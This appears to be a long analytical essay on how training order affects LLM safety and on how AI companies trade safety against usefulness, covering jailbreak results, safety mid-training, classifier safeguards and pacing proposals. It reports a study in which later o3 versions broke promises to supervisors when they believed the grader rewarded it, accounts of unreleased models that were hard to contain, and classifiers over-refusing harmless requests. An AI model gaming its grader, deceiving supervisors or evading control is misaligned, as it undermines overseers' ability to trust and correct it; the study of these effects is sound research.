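Tice and colleagues filtered out text that discusses AI. This reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, while adding examples of good behaviour reduced them to 9%. The filter removed about 9% of the pretraining text and barely changed average capability, which was 48% compared with 49% for the ordinary model. Whether a filter is worth using therefore depends on the safety property a developer wants. Removing knowledge is a reasonable way to prevent a model from helping with a particular weapon, if the developer can accept losing the legitimate uses of that knowledge too. For good behaviour in general, these experiments suggest that showing the model harmful situations together with a good response works better than filtering.

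## Capability first, safety first or both together after pretraining

Developers do most of a model's safety training, and much of its reasoning training, after pretraining. They can choose the order more freely at this stage than in pretraining, where Sam and colleagues varied how early they added safety material to the general text. Developers can train a model to reason first and to be safe afterwards, do the reverse, or train both at once. The main difficulty is that each kind of training can damage what the previous one achieved.

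### How later training undoes earlier safety

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning a safety-trained chat model can make it less safe even when the user means no harm. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) cites this alongside a later result by Qi and colleagues, that safety training often affects mainly the first few words of an answer. The later result may help explain the earlier one. If a model's safety depends on opening with "I can't", then fine-tuning on harmless tasks, where every answer opens by helping, could weaken that tendency.

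More recent models show the same problem, though unevenly. DeepSeek made a reasoning version of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by training it on worked solutions from DeepSeek's R1 model, a process called distillation. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* tested this version on harmful requests with added text urging it to comply, and 58.6% of the attacks succeeded. The paper reports 7.9% for the model without distillation, but lists that model as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an earlier release, so differences between the two Llama versions could explain part of the gap. Two Qwen models resisted this kind of attack better after distillation, though one of them started as a base model, which probably had little safety training to lose.

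The same paper compares assistants and reasoning models that developers trained separately from a shared base model. Ordinary jailbreaks generally succeeded more often against the reasoning models, but these models recovered better when an attacker supplied the opening words of the answer. The effect of reasoning training on these models' safety therefore depends on the attack.

Restoring safety afterwards can damage reasoning in turn. *ThinkSafe* (2026) calls this a "two-sided regression". The main model in Huang and colleagues' study lost safety during reasoning training and then reasoning ability during refusal training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* found a similar loss of reasoning in a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, whose reasoning accuracy fell from 57.8% to between 18.5% and 40.7%, depending on the safety data. Refining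 the safety examples to suit the model raised the two lowest results from 18.5% to 48.7% and from 21.1% to 42.3%.

In these cases, the developer trained one property at a time, and the one trained first weakened. The cause could be the order, or it could be that the later training left out the earlier property.

### SafeWork-R1: capability first, then both

In *SafeWork-R1*, Shanghai AI Lab (2025) started with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an assistant that handles images and text, and taught it to write long worked solutions. The lab then trained the model with reinforcement learning in two stages, first on general tasks alone and then on general tasks, safety and moral values together. In the second stage, separate models called verifiers scored its answers.

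The lab gives three reasons for this order. It had observed that models tend to forget safety during later training on complex tasks. It also wanted to keep the easier safety tasks from overwriting the harder general skills. Finally, it expected a more capable model to understand instructions better and so avoid unsafe answers in complicated situations.

Forgetting is a good reason not to finish safety training early, but it doesn't favour capability first over training both from the start, since both approaches would include safety training in the final stage. The expectation about more capable models does favour capability first. It is plausible for requests that are hard to interpret, such as a harmless question paired with a picture that makes it dangerous, though a model can recognise the danger and still comply.

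These are the main results, in per cent, where higher is better:

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | SafeWork-R1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four safety tests | 63.4 | 89.2 | +25.8 |
| Average of two tests of values | 49.9 | 64.9 | +15.0 |
| Harmless answers under attacks over several turns | 60.6 | 90.2 | +29.6 |
| Average of five reasoning tests | 61.2 | 68.9 | +7.7 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 86.3 | 74.9 | −11.4 |

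The model became much safer and better at reasoning. On the safety test that measures over-refusal, it accepted 99.2% of harmless questions, up from 91.2%, so the safety gain doesn't come simply from refusing more.

The lab's claim of "no significant drop" in instruction following is hard to accept, because the score on IFEval fell by 11 points. The test has about 500 prompts, so chance could explain a fall of only roughly 5 points (author's calculation). Including IFEval with the five reasoning tests reduces the average capability gain from 7.7 to 4.6 points, and half of the gain on those five comes from one test of olympiad problems. SafeWork-R1 therefore improved on several kinds of capability but got worse at following instructions, which may matter more to someone who wants an assistant to keep to a format or a word limit.

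The attack test results also call for some caution, because the same verifier rewarded safe answers in training and judged the answers in these tests. Training could have taught the model to satisfy that verifier in particular, and when the lab read some of the conversations itself, it found harmful content that the verifier had not rated as very harmful. The model also made large gains on the four main safety tests, which are published benchmarks, although a member of the SafeWork-R1 team helped create one of them.

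A later stage, in which the model learns to search the web, shows how a developer can train two competing properties together. Rewarding only correct answers can make a model overconfident. On four search tests, GPT-4.1 answered correctly more often than the older GPT-4o (49% against 36%), but it was also confident and wrong more often (46% against 28%). The lab rewarded accuracy but required a reliability measure $U$ to reach a target of 0.9, and adjusted the weight $\lambda$ on reliability after each step:

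$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda_{\text{old}}\, e^{\beta(0.9 - U)}.$$

If $\beta$ is 1, the weight rises by about 22% when $U$ is 0.7 and falls by about 5% when $U$ is 0.95, so training concentrates on whichever property is lagging. The 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 26% to 43%, and confident wrong answers fell from 43% to 8%. The original model evidently had considerable room to improve on both.

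### The AI-45° Law

The lab presents SafeWork-R1 as a step towards the AI-45° Law, which Yang, Lu and colleagues proposed in 2024. The law is a guiding principle, not an observed regularity, and it holds that safety and capability should advance in step. Its name refers to the 45-degree line that a developer who follows it would trace on a chart of safety against capability. *SafeWork-R1* says that current models are moving further from this line because their capability is growing faster than their safety.

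The angle depends on how the two axes are scaled. The average gains in the table, 25.8 points in safety and 7.7 in reasoning, give an angle of about 73 degrees. Using only the over-refusal and PhD-level science tests would give about 41 degrees (author's calculation). Neither angle is more correct, since nobody has defined how much safety equals a point of capability.

The principle is more useful as a warning against letting safety fall behind than as a guide to training order, because a developer could satisfy it by training safety and capability together or by alternating between them in small steps. SafeWork-R1 follows it only loosely, since its first stage of reinforcement learning trains only for capability.

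### COSMO-RL's similar pipeline

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on SafeWork-R1, use the same two stages on the same original model in *COSMO-RL* and give much the same reasons for them. Their model averages 85.2% on the four safety tests. Its scores on values, reasoning and instructions are identical to SafeWork-R1's to the last decimal, so the paper isn't independent evidence of those gains. The pipeline also improved a 7-billion-parameter model on all five safety and values tests and on four of five capability tests, with no change on the fifth, so it doesn't seem to depend on a very large model.

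Ding and colleagues more openly acknowledge a tension between safety and instruction-following, and say that their model sometimes refuses harmless requests. On a test of questions that are safe or dangerous depending on an accompanying picture, their model handled 86.5% of the safe cases correctly, while four commercial models scored 97.8% or more. On the dangerous cases, it scored 55.3%, compared with 18.3% to 43.2% for the commercial models.

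The paper also compares "joint" with "staged" training, which sounds like a test of the order of safety and capability. In fact it varies whether the model trains on images first, text first or both together:

| Training order | Safe cases handled correctly | Dangerous cases handled correctly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, then text | 98.2% | 23.3% | 60.8% |
| Text, then images | 96.0% | 32.0% | 64.0% |
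| Both together | 86.5% | 55.3% | 70.9% |

Training on both together gave the best average, though partly because it made the model more cautious in general. Comparing only the two staged orders would not have shown this. Likewise, researchers who compare only safety first and capability first could miss a better mixture.

### Safety Mid-Training: both together before post-training

In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) teach safety and general reasoning together between pretraining and post-training, because they think both draw on the same steps. For example, helping a user recover an account requires knowing how authentication works and who should end up in control of the account. The same knowledge helps in recognising a request to break into somebody else's account.

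The training data came from about 185,000 prompts, most of them harmless. For each one, the model being trained wrote a structured document covering the user's goal, the relevant knowledge, the constraints, the possible consequences, the best response and how to check it. It then wrote its reasoning and an answer. Another model rejected poor attempts, and the rest became about 200 million tokens of training text.

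Zhao and colleagues tested this on three raw Qwen3 models. Attack success fell by 72% to 81%, averaged over seven safety tests that shared no source with the training data:

| Model | Raw model | After mid-training | After mid-training, then general-only tuning | General-only tuning without mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.4% | 8.4% | 11.2% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.1% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 13.6% |
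| Qwen3-8B | 25.4% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 11.6% |

General-only tuning means instruction tuning on about 10,000 examples, none of them about safety.

Capability rose as well, and for the smallest model it almost doubled. But a raw model often does badly on tests because it hasn't learned to answer questions properly, and ordinary instruction tuning corrects that too. It is therefore fairer to compare the models after both have had the same tuning. Zhao and colleagues did this with worked answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaging over three mixtures of safety and general data:

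| Model | Raw model | After mid-training | Raw model, then tuning | Mid-training, then tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.8 | 58.6 | 60.4 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 73.1 | 69.0 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.0 |

After tuning, the capability gain had disappeared at two model sizes and was about 5 points at the third. The safety gain remained at every size, with attack success 43% to 64% lower than without mid-training (author's calculation). So mid-training made these models safer without visibly reducing their final capability, but the evidence that it makes them more capable is much weaker.

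Zhao and colleagues kept the total amount of data fixed, varied the share of harmful prompts, and found that 25% gave the best balance. Training on harmful prompts alone cut attack success to zero, but the model refused far more harmless requests and lost capability. Attack success stayed high when the model trained only on general prompts, which is evidence against the idea that general reasoning practice will make a model safe without any safety examples.

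### What survived training without safety data

During general-only tuning, attack success on the mid-trained models rose by only 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues report that these models ended up 70% to 75% safer than a comparison group that had learned from Claude's answers. Compared with raw models tuned on their own answers, as in the table, the reduction in attack success is 44% to 57% (author's calculation).

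They also trained the same raw models on safety material from Maini and colleagues and from Tice and colleagues, both originally designed for pretraining. When the later tuning included safety examples, these models were nearly as safe as the mid-trained ones. Without those examples, their attack success was 7 to 25 points higher, compared with about 2 points for Zhao and colleagues' material. All three materials came before tuning, so timing alone can't explain the difference. The content of the material must also have mattered, and perhaps how closely it resembled later training.

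The result for reinforcement learning looks even more impressive but is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues trained a raw and a mid-trained Qwen3-4B on 5,000 prompts, once with safety prompts included and once without. Leaving out the safety prompts lowered the final safety score by 13.2 points for the raw model and 1.4 points for the mid-trained model. Without those prompts, the raw model had no safety training to forget, so the 13.2-point difference shows how much it would have learned from them. The mid-trained model's 1.4-point difference is better evidence of retention and suggests that its safety held up well.

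The later training in each of these tests was short. A commercial developer may use far more reinforcement learning, which could remove a habit that lasted through training on 5,000 prompts.

### Later versions of o3 and their graders

Long reinforcement learning may teach a model to aim for whatever its grader rewards, which would be worse than making it forget its refusals. The grader, which may be a program or another model, scores each answer during training. A model can raise its score by doing the task well or by working out what the grader rewards. Both produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants.

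Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capability training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents saying the opposite. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to its supervisor.

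| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty came to depend much more on what it believed the grader wanted. If it had simply become less honest, it would have broken more promises in both columns.

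A late version might also be more sensitive to any new document, whoever's preferences it describes. Højmark and colleagues checked this with 14 coding tests on matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. Later versions increasingly followed the grader when the documents said its preferences conflicted with those of users or developers, but changed much less when the conflict was between two other parties. The effect therefore seems specific to graders, although its size varied between tests.

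These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the experiment doesn't show how much safety training before or during the run would have helped. The effect also may not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too different from o3's, but nobody has yet established which differences matter.

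If the effect is common, it weakens the evidence for every recipe. A model that follows its grader will do well on a safety test whenever it predicts that the test rewards safety. Extra safety training might then teach it only to recognize when graders reward safety. High scores after joint training, as with SafeWork-R1, can't rule this out, because a model whose goal is safety and one whose goal is a good score would give the same answers.

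### Why some traits spread in reinforcement learning

Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have started to work out when this should happen. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published by Apollo Research in December 2026, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures in reinforcement learning that make a trait more or less common. One prediction is that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, including seeking reward.

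To see why, suppose a model makes 1,000 practice attempts at one kind of task. A trick that works only on that task can get up to 1,000 rounds of reinforcement, and so can the general habit of working out what the grader checks. If the developer spreads the attempts evenly over ten kinds of task, each trick can get only 100 rounds, but the general habit can still get 1,000. *Physics of RL* reports a similar pattern in an earlier toy model, where enough variety made reward-seeking dominate even when it was very rare at the start.

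Variety should also favour good general habits, such as doing what the user asked, provided graders reward them reliably. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning aimed at beneficial traits in realistic situations improved dozens of measures of aligned behaviour, including in areas the training did not cover. That is encouraging, although a reward-seeking model could show some of the same improvement if it recognised what the tests measured.

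The order of training could matter here because of the state in which a model enters reinforcement learning. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the starting state strongly affects the outcome. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, the model has a score for each strategy, and a higher score makes the strategy more likely. The average change in the score for strategy $i$ is proportional to

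$$p_i\,(R_i - \bar{R}),$$

where $p_i$ is how often the model uses the strategy, $R_i$ is the reward it earns, and $\bar{R}$ is the model's average reward. Suppose a model works honestly on 30% of attempts, games the grader on 10% and fails on 60%. Honest work and gaming both earn 1, and failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.4. The change is then proportional to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for honest work and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for gaming. Honest work gains three times as fast, and its lead grows. If gaming had started at 30% and honest work at 10%, the lead of gaming would have grown instead.

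This is a reason to do some safety training first, at least for honesty and not cheating. The argument depends on honest work and gaming the grader earning about the same reward. If the grader can't detect faked test results, gaming earns more, and a head start for honesty may only delay the model's switch to gaming. A developer who relies on early safety training therefore still needs good graders later.

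### Which recipes tested the order

Nobody in this group of studies compared safety first with capability first using equal data. This is what they did compare:

| Source | Order used | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| *SafeWork-R1* | General tasks, then safety and general tasks together | The original model |
| Ding and colleagues | The same | The original model, and different orders of images and text |
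| Zhao and colleagues | Both together, then ordinary post-training | Post-training alone, other safety material, and the same data used for fine-tuning |
| Kumar and colleagues | Easy safety examples, then hard ones | The same examples in random order |

SafeWork-R1 and COSMO-RL show that training capability first, then capability and safety together, can work, but not that it works better than any other order. The second stage may have produced most of the benefit, in which case a model that skipped the first stage and spent longer on the second might have done just as well.

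Zhao and colleagues come closer to an equal comparison. They trained Qwen3-4B on the same self-generated reasoning data through either mid-training or ordinary fine-tuning. Attack success was 7.5% after mid-training and 22.8% after fine-tuning, and capability scores were 74.7 and 68.9. They attribute the difference to the stage of training. But both copies started from the same raw model and trained on this data next, so neither got it earlier. The difference must come from how the training worked. For example, mid-training taught the model to predict every token, including those in users' prompts. The result may be useful to developers, but it isn't evidence about the order of training.

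Kumar and colleagues isolated the effect of order, but only within safety training. They trained three models without safety guardrails on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. Some copies were trained on the pairs in random order and others from easy to hard, for the same number of steps. Averaged over three safety tests and three training runs per model, 23.5% of answers were harmful after training in random order and 19.3% after training from easy to hard (author's calculation). Their full method reduced this to 9.9%, but it also changed how they sampled the examples and what they compared the model with during training. Order alone accounts for about 4 points of the 13.6-point reduction.

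A proper test would take little compute at this scale. A researcher could train three copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on the same 2,500 safety prompts and 2,500 general prompts. One copy would get the safety prompts first, another the general prompts first, and the third a mixture throughout. The researcher would then test all three, give them the same further training on general tasks, and test them again, so that the results don't just reflect which prompts came last.

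### Where the sand cone analogy fails

Ferdows and De Meyer advise factories to keep enlarging their earlier layers, starting with quality, and much of this evidence fits that advice. SafeWork-R1's lab continued general training while it added safety, and kept safety data in a later stage that taught the model to reason more briefly. Huang and colleagues trained their model on one thing at a time, and it lost much of what it had learned before. Zhao and colleagues' models are a partial exception, since they kept most of their safety without new safety data, at least for a short time.

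But the reason for continuing is different. In the sand cone model, what people learn from quality work later helps them cut costs. It isn't obvious that learning to refuse dangerous requests helps a model with mathematics. Zhao and colleagues tried to create such a link with their shared structure. When they removed either relevant knowledge or possible consequences from the structure, capability fell by more than ten points. This suggests that thinking through knowledge and consequences helps with ordinary tasks, but not that the safety examples themselves help.

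Neglect also affects models differently from factories. A factory that focuses on cutting costs may let quality slip, but its staff still know how to inspect parts. Training a model on one skill can directly disturb the parameters that support another, so continued safety training repairs ongoing damage as well as building anything new.

A developer can also undo mistakes more easily than a factory manager. If reasoning training has ruined a model's refusals, the developer can go back to a saved copy and try a different mixture of training data. Once training ends, the parameters stop changing, so the developer doesn't have to keep adding safety examples to preserve what the model has learned. That need returns if a customer fine-tunes the model or the developer trains the next model from it.

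## How AI companies trade safety against usefulness and speed

Better training methods can reduce the capability a model loses to safety training, but its developer still has to decide how much else to give up for safety. A company can also spend money on monitoring, withhold a model from some customers, or postpone training the next one. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted or delayed some of their strongest models in 2026, and these decisions give some idea of what companies give up for safety.

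### Redwood Research's safety budget

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, presents a simple model of such decisions. In it, a developer wants its AI system to be both safe and useful, but will give up only so much usefulness for safety. That limit is its safety budget. Better safety methods push out the frontier, the best achievable combinations of safety and usefulness, so the same sacrifice yields more safety. A larger budget moves the developer along the frontier towards safety, and at the extreme it could mean not training or releasing a model at all.

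One way to measure usefulness is by speed: how fast the developer makes progress, compared with how fast it would go if it ignored the risks from its own AI. This puts staff time, computing and delays into a single unit. Suppose a developer expects 100 security incidents a year and can choose among three measures, each of which prevents different incidents (the numbers are invented):

| Measure | Slowdown | Incidents prevented |
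|---|---|---|
| Monitoring its coding agents | 2% | 40 |
| Reviewing training data by hand | 3% | 20 |
| Outside audit | 5% | 35 |

With a budget of 5%, the developer prevents the most incidents by choosing monitoring and data review, which together prevent 60. If someone finds a way to do the audit for 3%, the same budget covers monitoring and the audit, which together prevent 75. If the audit doesn't improve but the developer doubles its budget to 10%, it can do all three and prevent 95.

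Redwood Research also argues that capability gains can enlarge the budget. The argument needs diminishing returns, meaning that each extra unit of progress is worth less to the developer than the one before. Suppose a company divides $E$ units of effort between progress $p$ and safety $s$ so as to maximise

$$4\ln p + \ln s.$$

The best split is where one more unit of effort is worth the same in progress as in safety. That means $4/p = 1/s$, so safety gets a fifth of the effort, or 20 units out of 100. Now suppose better AI tools let the company do 150 units of work. If it put all 50 extra units into progress, another unit of progress would be worth 4/130, or about 0.03, while another unit of safety would be worth 1/20, or 0.05. The company would therefore do better to move effort into safety until safety gets 30 units.

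This is a form of accumulation, since a gain in capability makes it easier for a company to do more safety work. Redwood Research expects the effect to be weaker in practice, because advances spread between companies through products, new hires, conversations and hacking. If a rival soon has the same tools, the company is under as much pressure as before. More safety work also doesn't guarantee lower risk. If the stronger model needs 40 units of safety work to be as safe as the old one, a company that goes from 20 units to 30 may still end up less safe.

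### Pressure from people with other priorities

The model works best in two situations. In one, the developer shares the concerns of the people who want more safety but is in a hurry, perhaps because it thinks a competitor catching up would be disastrous. In the other, the developer cares less about the risks but will make concessions up to a limit, for example because valuable employees might quit. Those employees know the company well enough to ask for the measures that reduce risk the most relative to what the developer gives up.

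According to the Redwood post, the model works badly when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer then looks for the most efficient way to satisfy them, which may not be the most efficient way to reduce risk. In the example above, if regulators could check an outside audit but not the internal monitoring, a company that wanted to please them would put its 5% into the audit and prevent 35 incidents instead of 60. Similarly, American manufacturers seem to have won customers with a safety certificate when their good safety record hadn't been enough.

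In such cases, "increase the safety budget" is poor advice, because more money may go to measures that merely look good. The post recommends asking for particular measures and judging each by its political feasibility, which depends on its cost and on how easily outsiders can understand and verify it. A law that capped the yearly risk of AI takeover would avoid the problem, since companies would look for the cheapest way to meet the cap, but the author doubts that it would work as intended. The author expects companies to run risks of perhaps 10% or 20% a year, which no regulator would knowingly accept, so any risk assessment that met the cap would probably be wrong. Those figures are one person's forecast, but the argument holds as long as the actual risk is much higher than regulators would tolerate.

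The post's author considers these cases plausibly more important than the ones the model fits. A large safety budget therefore shows that somebody is putting pressure on the company, but not that the spending provides much protection.

### Why the tax may rise before it falls

AI can do research on AI, so a developer's safety tax depends on whether AI speeds up capability research or safety research more. Suppose a company needs one unit of safety research for every ten units of capability research, and a unit of either takes the same effort. The company then has to spend 9% of its research effort on safety. If AI triples the output of capability researchers but only doubles that of safety researchers, the share rises to 13%. If AI instead triples the output of safety researchers and doubles that of capability researchers, the share falls to 6%.

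Capability research may well speed up first, because it is easy to score a model on mathematics or programming, whereas recognising progress on safety often takes judgement. If so, the safety tax could peak when AI systems are moderately better than people at research. Weaker systems have few ways to cause a global catastrophe by themselves, so they need fewer safeguards. By the time systems are much stronger, researchers may have had enough practice and enough help from AI to know which designs are safe, so staying safe may require little sacrifice of usefulness or speed.

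The prediction that the safety tax will fall again is the weaker part of this argument. It depends on safety methods developed for one generation of AI carrying over to the next, but a new way of building AI could make them useless. It also depends on developers getting through the most dangerous period without a disaster. The tax could also be lower than the argument predicts, if AI helps safety research more than capability research even in the middle period. Either way, a low safety tax today is weak evidence about the tax a few generations from now.

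### From Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic released its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, about 150 according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company declined to release it publicly because it was too good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic gave up two months of sales to everyone else, but the delay gave the selected organisations time to fix their software before other people had a similarly capable model.

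On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or getting sensitive biological information. A small group of security and infrastructure organisations could use a sister model, Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted.

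Classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, check users' requests to Fable 5. If a classifier detects a high-risk topic, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a message explaining the switch. If a classifier flags a harmless request by mistake, the user is better off than with a refusal because the weaker model can still answer. Protection against dangerous requests depends on Opus 4.8 refusing or being unable to help much.

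Whether these safeguards made Anthropic's product less useful depends on what the company would have done without them. If it would have released Fable 5 anyway, they made the product worse for users whose requests went to Opus. If it would have kept the model restricted, as it did with Mythos Preview, they gave the public access to a better model. Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model safely and quickly, which suggests that it would otherwise have released the model later. In that case, the safeguards made the model's capabilities available sooner. Comparing one model before and after safeguards are added would miss this gain, because the comparison assumes that both versions would be released.

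OpenAI ended up with a similar arrangement. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company was slowing the release of its Astra model because it might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Two weeks later, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the company planned to release Astra broadly but at first give only trusted testers access to its strongest cybersecurity abilities.

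### What the safeguards cost users

Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average. Their effect on overall performance was probably small. *Behold Mythos!*, a deeplearning.ai report on the launch, reports that with the fallback switched on, Fable 5 scored four points higher than the next-best model, Opus 4.8, on an index of capability tests run by the company Artificial Analysis. If 5% of the test tasks went to Opus, and Fable's lead was the same on every task, then Fable would have led by 4.2 points without the safeguards, which means they lowered its score by 0.2 points (author's calculation).

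But the average doesn't show which users are affected. A rate of 5% could mean that every user gets the weaker model once in 20 sessions, or that one user in 20 gets it every time. The second is probably closer to the truth, since a virologist asks about viruses far more often than a novelist does. The users who lose most are therefore likely to be security researchers and biologists, some of whom work on preventing the same harms as the safeguards.

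Most of the blocked requests may also be harmless. Suppose one session in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifiers catch 95% of those. Out of a million sessions, they would catch 950 dangerous ones. If they triggered in 50,000 sessions altogether, about 98% of those would be harmless. The share of dangerous sessions is invented, but most of the blocked requests will be harmless whenever a safeguard triggers much more often than dangerous requests occur. Penn, a representative of Anthropic, acknowledged in an interview with Fortune (2026) that the safeguards might block some harmless requests at first, and added that the company had wanted to make the model available as soon as it safely could.

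Anthropic later revised its biology classifier so that it would trigger on fewer harmless requests. It described the harmless uses in more detail in the classifier's rules, asked a range of experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples based on those rules. Anthropic reports that the new version triggers on far fewer harmless requests but still generally triggers on dangerous ones.

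A developer can always make a classifier block fewer harmless requests by lowering its sensitivity, but this moves along the frontier, because the classifier then misses more dangerous requests. Retraining with better examples can push the frontier outwards, reducing one kind of error without increasing the other. The word "generally" leaves some doubt about which of these happened. Anthropic would need to compare both error rates on the same requests, before and after the change, to settle it.

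These figures leave out other drawbacks. Running the classifiers takes computing power. To help it deal with malicious use, Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days, which matters to companies with confidential records. According to Axios, Anthropic updated Fable and Mythos in September in response to complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals.

### Models held back and training postponed

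Safeguards on a public model don't restrict how its developer uses AI internally. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described a model that Anthropic had no plans to release but that its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it and costs the company sales, but the company can still use it to build the next model.

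By November the dispute had moved on to whether to release the strongest models at all. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the companies had models far more powerful than the public ones, but had struggled to make them safe enough to release and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. The accounts are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter, but both companies' replies were consistent with part of the story. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company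 might hold back even when doing so was costly.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (its parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" when American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead. No incident had forced the delay, and Amodei was prepared to extend it.

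This delay is the time component of the alignment tax. The true loss may be less than six weeks, because staff can keep working on data and methods while they wait, and better security might prevent a theft that would have wiped out the company's whole lead.

### Amodei's waiting period

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had argued for slowing capability gains so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had already asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and government control over the pace of frontier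 AI development.

The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. During that time, a company could sell a significantly more capable frontier model but couldn't use it to improve the capabilities of later ones. The aim is to prevent a chain in which each model quickly builds its successor without people understanding the result. Anthropic adopted its own trial version, lasting 14 days.

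The delay this causes depends on how much the new model would have helped. If it speeds up research by a factor $a$, and the company carries on with the old model during a wait of $w$ days, it falls behind by

$$w\left(1 - \frac{1}{a}\right)$$

days of work at the new speed. These are the resulting delays, in days (author's calculation):

| Speed-up from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
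|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 1.5 times | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 times | 9 | 40 | 60 |

So the rule slows development only a little while AI is of modest help to researchers, and more as that help grows, which is when Amodei wants development to slow. The slowdown increases automatically with the danger the rule addresses, which is rare among safety measures.

### Objections to the proposal

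The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that a 14-day wait is far too short. Even if six more generations of models separated us from a system nobody could stop, and no progress took place during the waits, the total delay would be 84 days. On the same assumptions, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months (author's calculation). The table suggests the true delays would be shorter. Häggström would prefer a company that might destroy the world to stop, whatever its competitors do.

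Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The disagreement is largely about what other companies would do. If the leader stops and nobody follows, the field reaches the same point a few months later. If the announcement persuades governments or rivals to stop too, it could achieve much more. Anthropic recommends 60 to 90 days but adopted 14, which is consistent with the concern about rivals. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to competition and pressure from investors. A common rule would ease the pressure from rivals.

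David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports the underlying argument that large laboratories can absorb fixed compliance costs but businesses with many small custom models can't. A $5 million audit would take 0.5% of a $1 billion budget and half of a $10 million one. This is a serious objection to auditing every model, but a weaker one to the waiting period, which would apply only to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities. VandeHei and Allen add that small models can be dangerous too, especially if users can download and modify them, so exempting them all would also be risky.

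Sacks had also warned in August that testing requirements would create long queues for approval and handicap the United States against China. Fortune (2026) replied that San Francisco's restaurants face more regulation than AI companies do at the federal level, yet the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it doesn't address Sacks's concern about China, because San Francisco's restaurants don't compete with Chinese ones.

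Others distrust the people making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives push companies towards danger but asks why the industry should regulate itself, particularly when Amodei's company is winning the race. This objection is a reason to give the decisions to a public body, which a law of the kind Amodei later outlined would partly do.

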